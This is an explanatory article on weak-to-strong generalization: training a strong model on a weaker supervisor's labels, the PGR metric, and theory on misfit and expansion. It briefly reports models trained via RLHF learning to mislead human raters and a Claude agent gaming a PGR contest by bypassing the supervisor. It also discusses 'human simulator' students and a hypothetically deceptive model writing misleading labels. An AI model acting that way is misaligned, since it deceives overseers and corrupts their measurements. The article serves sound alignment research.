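# Training a Strong AI Model to Match a Weak Supervisor: Alignment Method or Loss of Capability?

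## Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor

In supervised training, an AI model learns from answers, demonstrations or ratings given by a supervisor. For most of the history of machine learning, the supervisor was better at the task than the model. For example, people labelled pictures for programs that could not yet recognise a cat. A *weak supervisor*, which may be a person or a smaller model, is less capable than the model it trains. Researchers call the more capable model the *student* and the supervisor's answers, some of which are wrong, *weak labels*.

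Critics say that training a strong model to match a weak supervisor simply makes the model worse at its tasks. Defenders say the model already has the ability it needs, so the supervisor only has to point it at the intended task. Which description fits depends on the training method and the baseline for comparison.

### How human judgements enter training

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does little else reliably. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on later-stage training, Lambert (2025) gives a large base model from Meta the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about senators, a gambling law and facts about the calendar.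 A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

In fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In the simplest form, the examples are prompts paired with good answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give those answers.

Judging two answers is usually quicker than writing a good one, so developers also train models on ratings. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations so that it answers questions. Next, people compare several of its answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned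 model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics problems with known solutions and programs with automatic tests, developers can reward correct results without having a rater judge them. Weak supervision is mainly a problem for tasks without such checks, such as judging whether a report is sound, a program does what its user intended, or advice is honest.

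The defenders rely on the idea of *elicitation*, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised a small open model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by changing only the later training and leaving most of the pretraining as it was. That fits the view that much of the ability was already there. But he thinks this view probably holds only for lighter training recipes, because leading developers now spend far more computing power on reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory on language models, lists several studies in which reinforcement learning only brought out what the base model could already do, but also one in which long enough training produced strategies that the base model lacked.

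### When the rater falls behind the model

RLHF works well as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask what happens when raters can't. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could be confident about whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and a reward model trained on such reviews would have to extend their judgments to cases the reviewers never understood.

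A supervisor's weakness can pass to the trained model through the reward model. The goal is correct answers, but the reward model learns to predict whether a person with limited time will approve of an answer, and training uses that prediction. When raters favour long, confident or flattering answers, the reward model learns the same preference and rewards the trained model for giving them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that, with models of that period, such training raised human approval while barely raising correctness, and that raters made more mistakes in judging answers afterwards.

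OpenAI has described the same difficulty in its own products. As ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler and harder for the people comparing its answers to spot. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* calls this "a fundamental limitation of RLHF". In some fields, models have also outperformed experts on particular tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024 doctors could still improve the models' answers by editing them, but by April 2025 two newer OpenAI models outscored physicians. The benchmark was OpenAI's own and an OpenAI model graded the answers, so the result is weak evidence about medicine, but it does show how quickly a supervisor can lose its advantage.

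Ansh, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, compares two broad ways to respond. *Scalable oversight* strengthens the supervisor, for example by having a model criticise its own answers to help the human rater. The alternative leaves the supervisor weak and tries to get the student to learn the right lesson from flawed labels. Ansh thinks researchers should combine the two freely and test them against each other.

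### The three-model experiment

Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people supervise a model that surpasses them at everything. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 paper from OpenAI, proposed an analogy that anyone with a small and a large model can test. The small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and the large one takes the place of the superhuman model.

The experimenters choose a task for which they have correct answers and fine-tune a small pretrained model on some of them. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the experimenters fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone. They also fine-tune another copy of the large pretrained model on correct labels. Finally, they give all three models the same test and score them against correct answers. The score of the large model trained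 on correct labels is the *strong ceiling*, which represents how well the large model can do the task when its supervision has no errors.

Burns and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task: answering questions from 22 language datasets converted to two-way choices, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On the preference task, the team measured only the reward model's accuracy. They did not train an assistant with it, so the experiment omits the reinforcement-learning step, in which a model can exploit its raters' blind spots.

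In almost every setting, the student scored higher than its supervisor and lower than the strong ceiling, a result called *weak-to-strong generalization*. One would expect the student to copy its supervisor instead, an outcome researchers call *imitation*, because its training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's answers, including the errors.

To say how far a student gets, they defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

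PGR = (student score − supervisor score) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

Suppose the three models score as follows.

| Model | Trained on | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (small model) | Correct labels | 60% |
| Student (large model) | Weak labels | 70% |
| Strong ceiling (same large model) | Correct labels | 80% |

The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student has made up 10 of them, so its PGR is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the student matched the ceiling, 0 means it only matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor has a PGR of exactly 0.

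### One result, several baselines

The student in the table scored 70%, which is 10 points above its supervisor and 10 points below the ceiling. It differs from the ceiling model only because it was trained on weak labels. The data don't favour reading this as a gain or as a loss. PGR is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so a defender and a critic can both correctly cite 0.5.

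Much of the dispute comes from this choice of baseline. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) compares the student with its supervisor and tries to explain the student's gain. *Trust Functions* (2026) compares the student with models trained on correct labels, stresses that a gap persists, and looks for ways to discard the bad labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates the question of whether the student beats its supervisor from the question of how much of the available performance it recovers, which PGR measures.

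Another baseline, which the formula leaves out, is what the large model could do before it was trained on weak labels. Suppose that with a well-written prompt and no fine-tuning, the large model in the table already answers 74% of the questions correctly. Its PGR after training is still 0.5, but training has lowered its accuracy by four points. In the OpenAI experiments, prompting the largest models with five correctly solved examples did about as well as fine-tuning them on many tasks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) therefore includes a carefully prompted model among its comparisons. Anyone who claims that weak supervision makes a model worse should say which comparison they mean, because a model can improve on its supervisor and still do worse than it did with a good prompt.

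PGR also ignores the size of the gap. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% give 0.5 too, although the student is only one point above its supervisor and one point below the ceiling. The fraction means very little when supervisor and ceiling are almost equal, and EleutherAI set aside four datasets on which all three of its models were close to perfect. A student can also get a high PGR without learning anything from its supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which copies of the company's Claude model searched for better ways to train a student on weak labels. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the supervisor at all. The researchers disqualified the entry.

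In the same project, two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a task of judging chat responses. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five further days. But when the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point and within the noise. Anthropic suggests that the trial was too simple, and it tested only one idea. Until someone repeats the 0.97 result at that scale, it is evidence only about one pair of small models on one dataset.

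### Two senses of "handicap"

A handicap, broadly, is any training choice that limits a model to its supervisor's level or to what the supervisor can check. People who call weak supervision a handicap may have either limit in mind.

A company might train a model to review structural engineering plans when no engineer it employs or could hire can reliably judge the hardest ones. It trains on its engineers' ratings because it has nothing better. The ceiling, a model trained on correct labels, is hypothetical here because those labels do not exist. The ratings lower the model's score by 10 points only in comparison with that model, which nobody can build.

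A second company has excellent labels, perhaps from plans whose buildings have since stood or failed. It could train the model on those outcomes and get the best reviewer available. Instead, it rewards only assessments whose reasoning an ordinary engineer can follow and check, because it wants to be able to catch the model's mistakes. The company knowingly accepts worse performance in exchange. Researchers call performance given up for safer or better-directed behaviour an *alignment tax*. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what the company gains from the restriction, and methods for imposing such a restriction vary widely.

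Weak-to-strong generalization differs from both companies' approaches. It starts from the first company's problem, poor labels with no better ones available, but its advocates hope that the student will surpass the supervisor. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), frames the question as whether the student follows the supervisor's underlying intent even on problems that the supervisor gets wrong. The second company might be content with a model that never went beyond what its engineers can check, but in weak-to-strong generalization a student that stops at the supervisor's level has failed, with a PGR of 0. An argument against deliberate restriction therefore doesn't necessarily apply to weak-to-strong generalization, and good PGR scores don't show that deliberate restriction is worth the loss of capability.

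The experiment also differs from the first company's position in ways that its authors acknowledge. The experimenters had correct labels, which they withheld from the student but used to grade the test. The supervisor's errors came from small models and may be hard for a large model to copy. Human errors are common in the text that large models learn from, so a future student could reproduce them much more easily. That text also contains plenty of human-level work on the tasks tested, so the student's ability may have been unusually easy to draw out. These last two differences suggest that the experiment was easier than the real case would be.

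### What is in dispute

As the example shows, training on a weak supervisor's output can lower performance compared with one baseline and raise it compared with another. Only some of these baselines are available to a developer.

Another question is whether the training improves alignment. *Capability* is what a model can do when it tries, and *alignment* is whether it tries to do what its developers or users intend. A test score of 70% doesn't show whether a student is attempting the right task and falling short, or is very capable and pursuing something else, such as the supervisor's approval. Similarly, if a restricted model causes less trouble than an unrestricted one, researchers still have to find out whether it is better aligned or only less able to cause trouble.

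The supervisor's error rate is known and fixed in the three-model experiment, but the error rate of human raters is unknown, and training a model on their ratings can raise it, as Wen and colleagues found in their 2024 study of raters. A student that follows its supervisor closely will repeat the supervisor's mistakes. If the student departs from its supervisor, someone has to judge whether each departure is a correction or a new mistake, and a supervisor weaker than the student is poorly placed to do that.

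## The argument that matching a weak supervisor only removes capability

The critics' case has four premises:

1. Training on weak labels pushes the student towards copying its supervisor, errors included, because a copy has the lowest training loss.
2. A perfect copy scores no higher than the supervisor.
3. The points that a student loses relative to the strong ceiling are capability that the training has removed.
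4. Copying answers does not improve the model's aims in cases that the supervisor never covered.

If all four are true, the developer has paid to turn a large model into a duplicate of a small one, and might as well deploy the small one.

### The pull towards copying

The training loss is a number that measures how far the student's answers are from the labels, and training adjusts the student to lower it. Take a yes-or-no question to which the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of q and the student gives "yes" a probability of p. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

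loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q, so the loss is lowest when the student's probability equals the supervisor's. This holds even when the supervisor is wrong, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. Burns and colleagues accept that, with unlimited training data, plain training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

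Even with limited training data, the students showed signs of copying their supervisors. On the ChatGPT preference task, a student close in size to its supervisor typically became more accurate throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before it had gone through the data once. Models usually memorise particular examples over repeated passes. These students had seen each example at most once, so they seem to have learned general patterns in their supervisors' mistakes.

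To estimate the damage, the team used the correct labels to find when each student was most accurate, and compared its accuracy then with its accuracy at the end of training. Stopping at the most accurate point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and about 15 on the language tasks. A developer without correct labels can't find that point, but could stop when the student best matches the weak labels, which left PGR on the language tasks about 10 points lower.

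Another way to measure copying is to count how often the student and supervisor give the same answer. The supervisor in the earlier example answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If these are yes-or-no questions, a student that was always right would agree with it on those 60. Suppose instead that a student gets 70 right and agrees with the supervisor on 80. It must have copied 25 of the supervisor's 40 errors, corrected the other 15, and missed 5 questions that the supervisor got right. It scores 10 points higher than the supervisor even though it copied more errors than it corrected. Burns and colleagues found high agreement on all three tasks and at every model size, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so their students were copying some of the errors.

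Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever its labels contain, and the team did not stop these students' training early. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has trouble reproducing a smaller model's mistakes, at least when it has little data to learn them from. The result is compatible with the fall in accuracy during training, because a large student's accuracy can fall from its peak and the student can still finish with fewer of the supervisor's errors than a small one. Theorists have tried to calculate how much a student gains from misfit, the disagreement with the weak labels that remains after training.

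Developers can also change the loss, so the first premise describes only one way of training. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The extra term slightly hurt smaller students and didn't help on some datasets.

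*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a LessWrong post from about November 2025 that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, is about how long a student can avoid copying its supervisor. The author treats each model as a set of hypotheses with probabilities. In the post's example, the weak model has two hypotheses about a series of coin flips, "always heads" and "always tails", and gives them equal probability. Labels drawn from it one at a time look like the flips of a fair coin. The student has both hypotheses and others, but "fair coin" may not be among them, and without it the student can't copy the labels exactly. The author compares this with emulators for old video games, which need a far more powerful computer than the original console.

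A commenter objected that this supervisor always believes the series is all heads or all tails, never mixed. The example does depend on drawing each label separately, which is easier to follow with answers than with coins. Suppose a supervisor gives good answers 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. The student considers only two hypotheses, that 95% of the answers it should give are good or that 95% are bad, and starts out thinking them equally likely. After ten labels, nine of them good, the first hypothesis is about 17 billion times as likely as the second. The student adopts the first and gives good answers more often than its supervisor does, because neither hypothesis matches the supervisor's rate of 90%.

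The student could also have a third hypothesis, "90% are good", that starts out 1,000 times less likely than the 95% hypothesis. After 100 labels, 90 of them good, it is still about 127 times less likely. After 1,000 labels in the same proportion, it is more than 900,000 times more likely, and the student copies its supervisor, including its bad answers.

The post's main claim is that the student goes back to copying the weak model once it is strong enough to have the exact hypothesis and sees enough labels to confirm it. The author thinks copying would also be easier if the student's pretraining text contained a lot of the weak model's output.

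The author proposes limiting how much the labels can change the student. An ordinary update treats a label as fact, while a softer one might only double the odds that the label is right. Softer updates alone would only slow the copying, so the author also wants to cap the supervisor's total influence, with each further label counting for sharply less than the ones before it. In the example above, influence equal to 100 labels would be more than enough to get the student to choose good answers over bad ones, but too little to establish the 90% pattern.

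The author admits the formal details are rushed and gives neither an experiment nor a rule for setting the bound. Early stopping is a crude version of the same idea, but in the OpenAI experiments, finding the best point to stop training required correct labels.

### What a student scores when it falls short of copying

The second premise is true by definition, but it supports the critics' conclusion only if real students nearly copy their supervisors, which depends on the task. On the preference task, the OpenAI students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. The suggestion to deploy the supervisor instead is therefore reasonable for the reward models in that experiment, but not for the language tasks.

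Critics can make a stronger claim, that plain training on weak labels fails even when the student doesn't become a copy of its supervisor. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, prove a version of it for a simplified model of the problem. They treat the strong model as a mixture of several ways of answering, which they call concepts, and the developer wants just one of them. The supervisor uses the right concept, but with less ability. In their running example, the concept is talking like a pirate. They asked Falcon-7B, a small open model, to play a pirate and say who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in character but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

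In the proof, each concept is a linear function, and training pulls the student towards the weak labels while holding it near its starting point. A number η sets the strength of that hold. The student's expected squared error is at least

(1/(1 + η))² × W + (η/(1 + η))² × S + (η/(1 + η)²) × C

W is the supervisor's squared systematic error, and S is the same quantity for the original strong model, which answers in a mixture of concepts. C is an interaction between the two errors and is never negative. If η is 0, nothing keeps the student close to the original model, and the bound is W. If η is very large, the student hardly changes, and the bound approaches S. The bound is half of W when η is 1, C is zero, and W and S are equal.

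No choice of η brings the error to zero, and more labels don't help, because plain training only moves the student along the line between two wrong answers. The bound still allows the student to be closer to the target than its supervisor is, so the proof doesn't rule out weak-to-strong generalization. The proof also depends on the supervisor's errors being systematic. If the weak labels are correct apart from random noise, a student trained on them has no lasting error but needs more data than it would with clean labels.

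The paper also proposes a remedy called refinement. The developer puts several of the supervisor's question-and-answer pairs into a prompt, adds a new question and has the original strong model answer it. The strong model infers from the examples what sort of answer the developer wants, but supplies the content itself. Given examples written in the voice of a pirate, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman while still talking like a pirate. The developer collects many such answers and fine-tunes the strong model on them instead of on the weak labels.

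In the simplified model, the error from misreading the examples shrinks exponentially as their number grows. It shrinks more slowly when the supervisor is worse, and it starts larger when the desired concept is rare in the strong model. The proof assumes the strong model already contains the desired concept and treats the examples as independent, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

They tested the remedy on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o graded the content and style of the answers separately, each from 1 to 10. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on a set of factual questions, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor. In the first row, the supervisor trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. The last row shows the results of imitating OpenAI's confidence method by giving each training question two answers, one from the supervisor and one from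 the strong model.

| Training method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of models trained on weak labels | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Refined labels | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Stand-in for the confidence method | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The chain learned the persona but lost much of its accuracy, while the stand-in stayed accurate but hardly learned the persona. Refinement did fairly well on both. With plain training on weak labels, content scores fell well below those of the original strong model, and they fell further as the labels got worse. In one case, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for words that rhyme with "instruct". Its answer before training included "conduct" and "construct". Its answer after training contained a pirate greeting and a promise to help, but no rhymes.

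On mathematics problems, plain training on weak labels often made GPT-3.5-Turbo considerably worse than it was before. Refined labels improved it but did little for GPT-4o-mini. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that a weakly supervised student should count as a success only if it beats the same strong model without weak supervision, a baseline that PGR leaves out.

By that standard, many of their plainly trained students failed, which is the critics' best evidence. But their strong models were finished chat models that already answered questions well, so training on weak labels could draw out little more ability and could damage a lot of what was there. Burns and colleagues started from base models, which have more ability left to draw out. The results also don't favour deploying the supervisor. A developer whose student is now worse than the original strong model should go back to the original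 and write a better prompt.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, uses a more general version of the same framework and finds that neither plain training nor refinement would reach the target, even with unlimited data. Refinement falls short because the strong model treats the supervisor's examples as good ones. It has no information about how they are flawed, so it usually continues to give some weight to the wrong concepts, and the new labels reflect that mistake.

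The paper then describes an idealised procedure that does reach the target. It identifies the strong model's separate concepts, estimates from the weak labels which mixture of them the developer wants, and combines the strong model's versions of those concepts in that mixture. In a small test with the persona task, the researchers sorted GPT-4o-mini's own answers into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster closest to the weak labels. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas plain training lowered accuracy and refinement taught it only part of the persona.

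The paper warns that the procedure may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The result still counts against the critics' general claim, because in this framework the supervisor's flawed output and the strong model's own answers together contain enough information to reach the target, though neither is enough alone. The loss of capability under plain training comes from that method, and weak supervision doesn't always have to cause it.

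### Lost ability and hidden ability

When a student model's score falls, training may have erased an ability, or the model may still have the ability but no longer use it in its answers. Either could be true of the GPT-3.5 model that gave no rhymes. A user who wants a rhyme gets none in either case, but a developer may be able to recover an ability that is only hidden.

Burns and colleagues looked for hidden ability with a *linear probe*. They froze a model's parameters, recorded the numbers in its final layer as it processed each question, and used the correct labels to find the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicted the right answer. A weighted sum can do little reasoning of its own, so its accuracy indicates how easily one can read the right answer from the model's internal state.

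The probe on the base model was right 72% of the time, averaged over some of the language datasets. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so the base model's final layer did not contain all the relevant information in an easily readable form. The team then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and fitted a new probe on correct labels. If training on weak labels had removed what the model knew about the task, this probe should have done worse than the first. Instead it reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. It was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained students' own answers.

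On these tasks, the third premise is at least partly wrong. Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, and the model's score fell short partly because its answers didn't show ability it had. Burns and colleagues cite a similar earlier result, in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the right concept clearly.

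The probe doesn't settle the question for every kind of weak training. It needed correct labels, so a developer without them couldn't use it to recover the ability. It also tested only the task that the student was training on, and a model can improve its grasp of one task while losing skill at another. Somerstep and colleagues saw accuracy fall in models that could already do the work, but they didn't probe those models to see what ability remained. A direct test would be to fine-tune a weakly trained student on a few correct labels and see how quickly it returns to its old score. A fast recovery would suggest that the student had kept the ability.

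### Aims in cases without labels

A student that matches its labels may have learned either to answer questions as well as it can or to predict what the supervisor would say. These two kinds of student give different answers only where the supervisor is wrong, and there the labels favour the one that predicts the supervisor. Theorists call this failure the *human simulator*, meaning a model that reports what a person would have said when it could have given its own best answer. On a new question too hard for the supervisor, such a student would make the mistake the supervisor would probably make.

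The labels alone therefore can't guarantee that a student learns the right aim, though in the best cases it learns something closer to it. In a handful of settings with the confidence term, Burns and colleagues found that the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor.

The persona experiments also show that a supervisor can pass on more than a list of answers. The fine-tuned models talked like pirates on test questions that were not in their training data, without being told to. The fourth premise is therefore too strong if taken literally, since a way of behaving carried over to cases without labels. But a persona is visible in every sentence. A student would find it much harder to infer whether the developer wants honest answers or answers that please the supervisor, because a few examples of each look much the same.

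The LessWrong author expects what the student saw in pretraining to limit this kind of carry-over. If weak labels work by steering the student to the closest behaviour it already knows, they can only produce behaviour that resembles something in its pretraining text. In many fields, the limit is therefore the best human work. Beyond that, the student's behaviour would depend on how this type of network happens to generalise, and the author sees less reason to expect it to be human-like.

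Researchers can test some of this by asking the student unfamiliar questions. In its 2026 project with automated researchers, Anthropic trained students to judge chat responses on one family of datasets and also tested them on two benchmarks outside that family. Such tests still need questions with known answers. The blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls relying on a student's answers where no one can check them a "leap of faith on generalization". The post's research had also not yet covered whether a reward model trained on weak labels stays accurate under reinforcement learning.

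Some readers ask why anyone would want labels from a weak model. If the strong model isn't deceptive, it could label the examples itself with fewer mistakes. When a task is so hard for the supervisor that its labels are little better than guesses, the strong model might learn more about what people want from a written instruction than from the labels.

The usual reply is that developers don't know whether they can trust the strong model and are trying to find a way to make it trustworthy. They may have better grounds for trusting a weaker model. The weak model also stands in for a person, so replacing its labels with the strong model's own would be like removing human judgement from the training and letting the model decide what people want. This is a good reply when trust is in doubt, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer weak labels from a supervisor who can't judge the task.

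Refinement falls between the two positions because the supervisor's examples indicate what kind of answer the developer wants, while the strong model writes the labels. This protects accuracy, as the persona scores show, but requires trusting the strong model. The models in the experiments had no apparent reason to write misleading labels. A deceptive model could write labels that imitated the supervisor's style and served its own aims, and a supervisor too weak to correct the original labels might not notice.

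## Why a trained model can outperform its supervisor

Plain training rewards a student for copying its supervisor, but the student can only copy errors it can express. Suppose the right answer to two questions is 10, and the supervisor answers 13 and 9. The student recognises the questions as paraphrases, so it gives both the same answer. The answer that best fits the two labels is their average, 11. The student has never seen a correct answer, yet its mean squared error is 1, while the supervisor's is (3² + 1²) ÷ 2, or 5.

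A different supervisor answers 13 and 11. Its errors are the same size as before, so its mean squared error is also 5. The student now answers 12, and its mean squared error is 4. This supervisor was too high both times, and a student that gives one answer to both questions can easily repeat that mistake.

### Misfit and the size of the gain

A developer can calculate misfit, the student's remaining disagreement with its weak labels, without knowing the correct answers. In the first case, the student's answer of 11 is 2 away from each label, so the misfit is 4. The student's error is also 4 lower than its supervisor's. In the second case, the misfit is 1, and the student's error is 1 lower than its supervisor's.

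Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this is no coincidence. Under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where all three quantities are mean squared differences. The student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it still disagrees with it.

The theorem applies to tasks with numerical answers, scored by squared error. It treats the strong model as a fixed *representation* (the numbers the pretrained model computes from an input) followed by a simple function that turns those numbers into an answer. Training changes only this function. The functions that training can produce must form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This is true when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but generally not when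 it adjusts the whole network.

The student must also be able to learn the correct function, as it can in the example, where it can answer 10 to both questions. Finally, training must find the function in the set that best fits the supervisor over all possible inputs, as if the student had unlimited weak labels. The theorem assumes nothing about how the supervisor makes its mistakes.

The proof is geometric. Each possible way of answering the questions is a point, and the squared distance between two points is their mean squared difference. The supervisor, the student and the truth are three such points. Training moves the student to the point nearest the supervisor within the set of functions it can learn. Because that set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from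 the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the inequality.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for less ideal conditions. If the best function the student could learn has a small error ε, the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to the square root of ε. Training on a limited number of weak labels adds further terms, which are inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

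In experiments with small artificial networks, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The team also tested three datasets on the physical properties of molecules, using a standard-sized pretrained model as the student and much smaller ones as supervisors. On the dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, every student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. The simple inequality therefore didn't hold exactly, as expected with limited data and an imperfect student. It still helped in choosing among eight students trained by different supervisors, because the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. But making the prediction requires the supervisor's true error, which a developer can't calculate without some correct answers.

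A large misfit alone isn't evidence of a gain. When the researchers swapped the models, so that the supervisor had the better representation, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same happened when they kept the larger network as the student but gave both networks very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. A larger model is a "strong" student in the theorem's sense only if it represents the task better than its supervisor does.

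### From numbers to classifications

Squared error is poorly suited to most of the language tasks in the OpenAI experiments, which are choices between two answers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, misfit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between student and supervisor, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The gain is an improvement in cross-entropy, so it can come from better probabilities without more correct answers.

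Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a limit on the gain as well. In classification, they show that

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C × √misfit

where C is a constant and both errors are KL divergences from the truth. A student that fits its weak labels almost perfectly can't be much better than its supervisor, or much worse. Training tries to make the misfit small, so its own objective limits how much the student can improve. The bound gives no indication of whether a student that disagrees with its supervisor has become better or worse. For that, one needs further assumptions, such as those in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues.

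A similar bound holds for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Calibration error is measured on a scale from 0 to 2, and the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−misfit)). This bound is loose, since even a misfit of 0.01 allows a difference of about 0.2. But it implies that a student that closely copies a badly calibrated supervisor will also be badly calibrated.

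Yao and colleagues tested the theory by training GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older language models, to pick the less harmful of two responses. A given student became more accurate with a more capable supervisor, but its calibration error first fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. Choosing the supervisor that makes a student most accurate may therefore make the student's stated confidence less reliable.

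### Errors that are costly to copy

The misfit theorem describes how much a student gains from supervisor errors it can't express, but a large model could probably express most of those errors individually. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why it might still not copy them. If the student gives similar answers to similar inputs, copying one wrong label would make it get nearby, correctly labeled examples wrong, which would raise the training loss.

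The condition is called *expansion*. Within a class, any sufficiently large group of examples that the supervisor labels wrongly must have many neighbours among those it labels correctly. Neighbours could be paraphrases, or texts that are close together in the model's representation. A constant c sets how many neighbours are required. If the group is half of the wrongly labelled examples, its neighbours must make up more than c times half of the correctly labelled ones.

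Suppose 1,000 film reviews are positive, the supervisor wrongly labels 100 of them negative, and c is 0.6. Suppose also that a student copies 50 of the 100 errors. The neighbours of those 50 reviews make up more than 30% (0.6 × 50%) of the 900 correctly labelled reviews, which is more than 270. A student that treats neighbours alike would have to label those negative too. It would contradict more than 270 of the supervisor's labels to match 50, so its training loss is lower if it labels the 50 positive.

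Earlier proofs of this type required that no small change to an input could change the student's answer, but real models don't meet that condition. Lang and colleagues require only that the answer stay the same for most small changes to most inputs.

In this account, the supervisor would make the same mistake if asked about the same review again, so collecting more labels for that review would not help. The student corrects the mistake by learning from other reviews that the supervisor labelled correctly. But if the supervisor misjudges every sarcastic review, for instance, the nearest neighbours of a sarcastic review may be other sarcastic reviews with the same wrong label. Expansion then fails, because the student can copy the mistake and still agree with the neighbouring labels. Scattered errors are therefore easier to correct than a consistent misconception, even if both produce the same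 number of wrong labels.

Lang and colleagues also show that a student's performance depends heavily on its representation. In their example, the supervisor is a pair of rules: a text containing "incredible" is positive, and one containing "horrible" is negative. It leaves all other texts unlabeled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest. It then repeats the rules' mistakes and is useless on texts that contain neither word. A student that puts a linear layer on top of a pretrained sentence model does better than the rules on the texts they cover, and reasonably well on the others. Both students learn from the same labels, but the second does better because the sentence model places texts with similar meanings close together.

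This second ability, answering well where the supervisor gave no label, matters to anyone who hopes to extend human judgement to problems that people can't judge. It too depends on neighbouring examples, because the unlabelled cases have to resemble labelled ones in the student's representation. Problems far beyond human ability might not resemble any labelled cases.

### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

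In the opening example, the right answer to both questions was 10, so the student could in principle be perfect. Suppose instead that the questions are not quite paraphrases and their right answers differ slightly. A student that gives the same answer to both will always make some error. Say its mean squared error is 2 even when it trains on correct labels. The supervisors make the same errors as before. One is 3 too high on one question and 1 too low on the other, and the second supervisor is 3 too high on one and 1 too high on the other.

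| | Too high, then too low | Too high both times |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Part of that error the student filters out | 4 | 1 |
| Part the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
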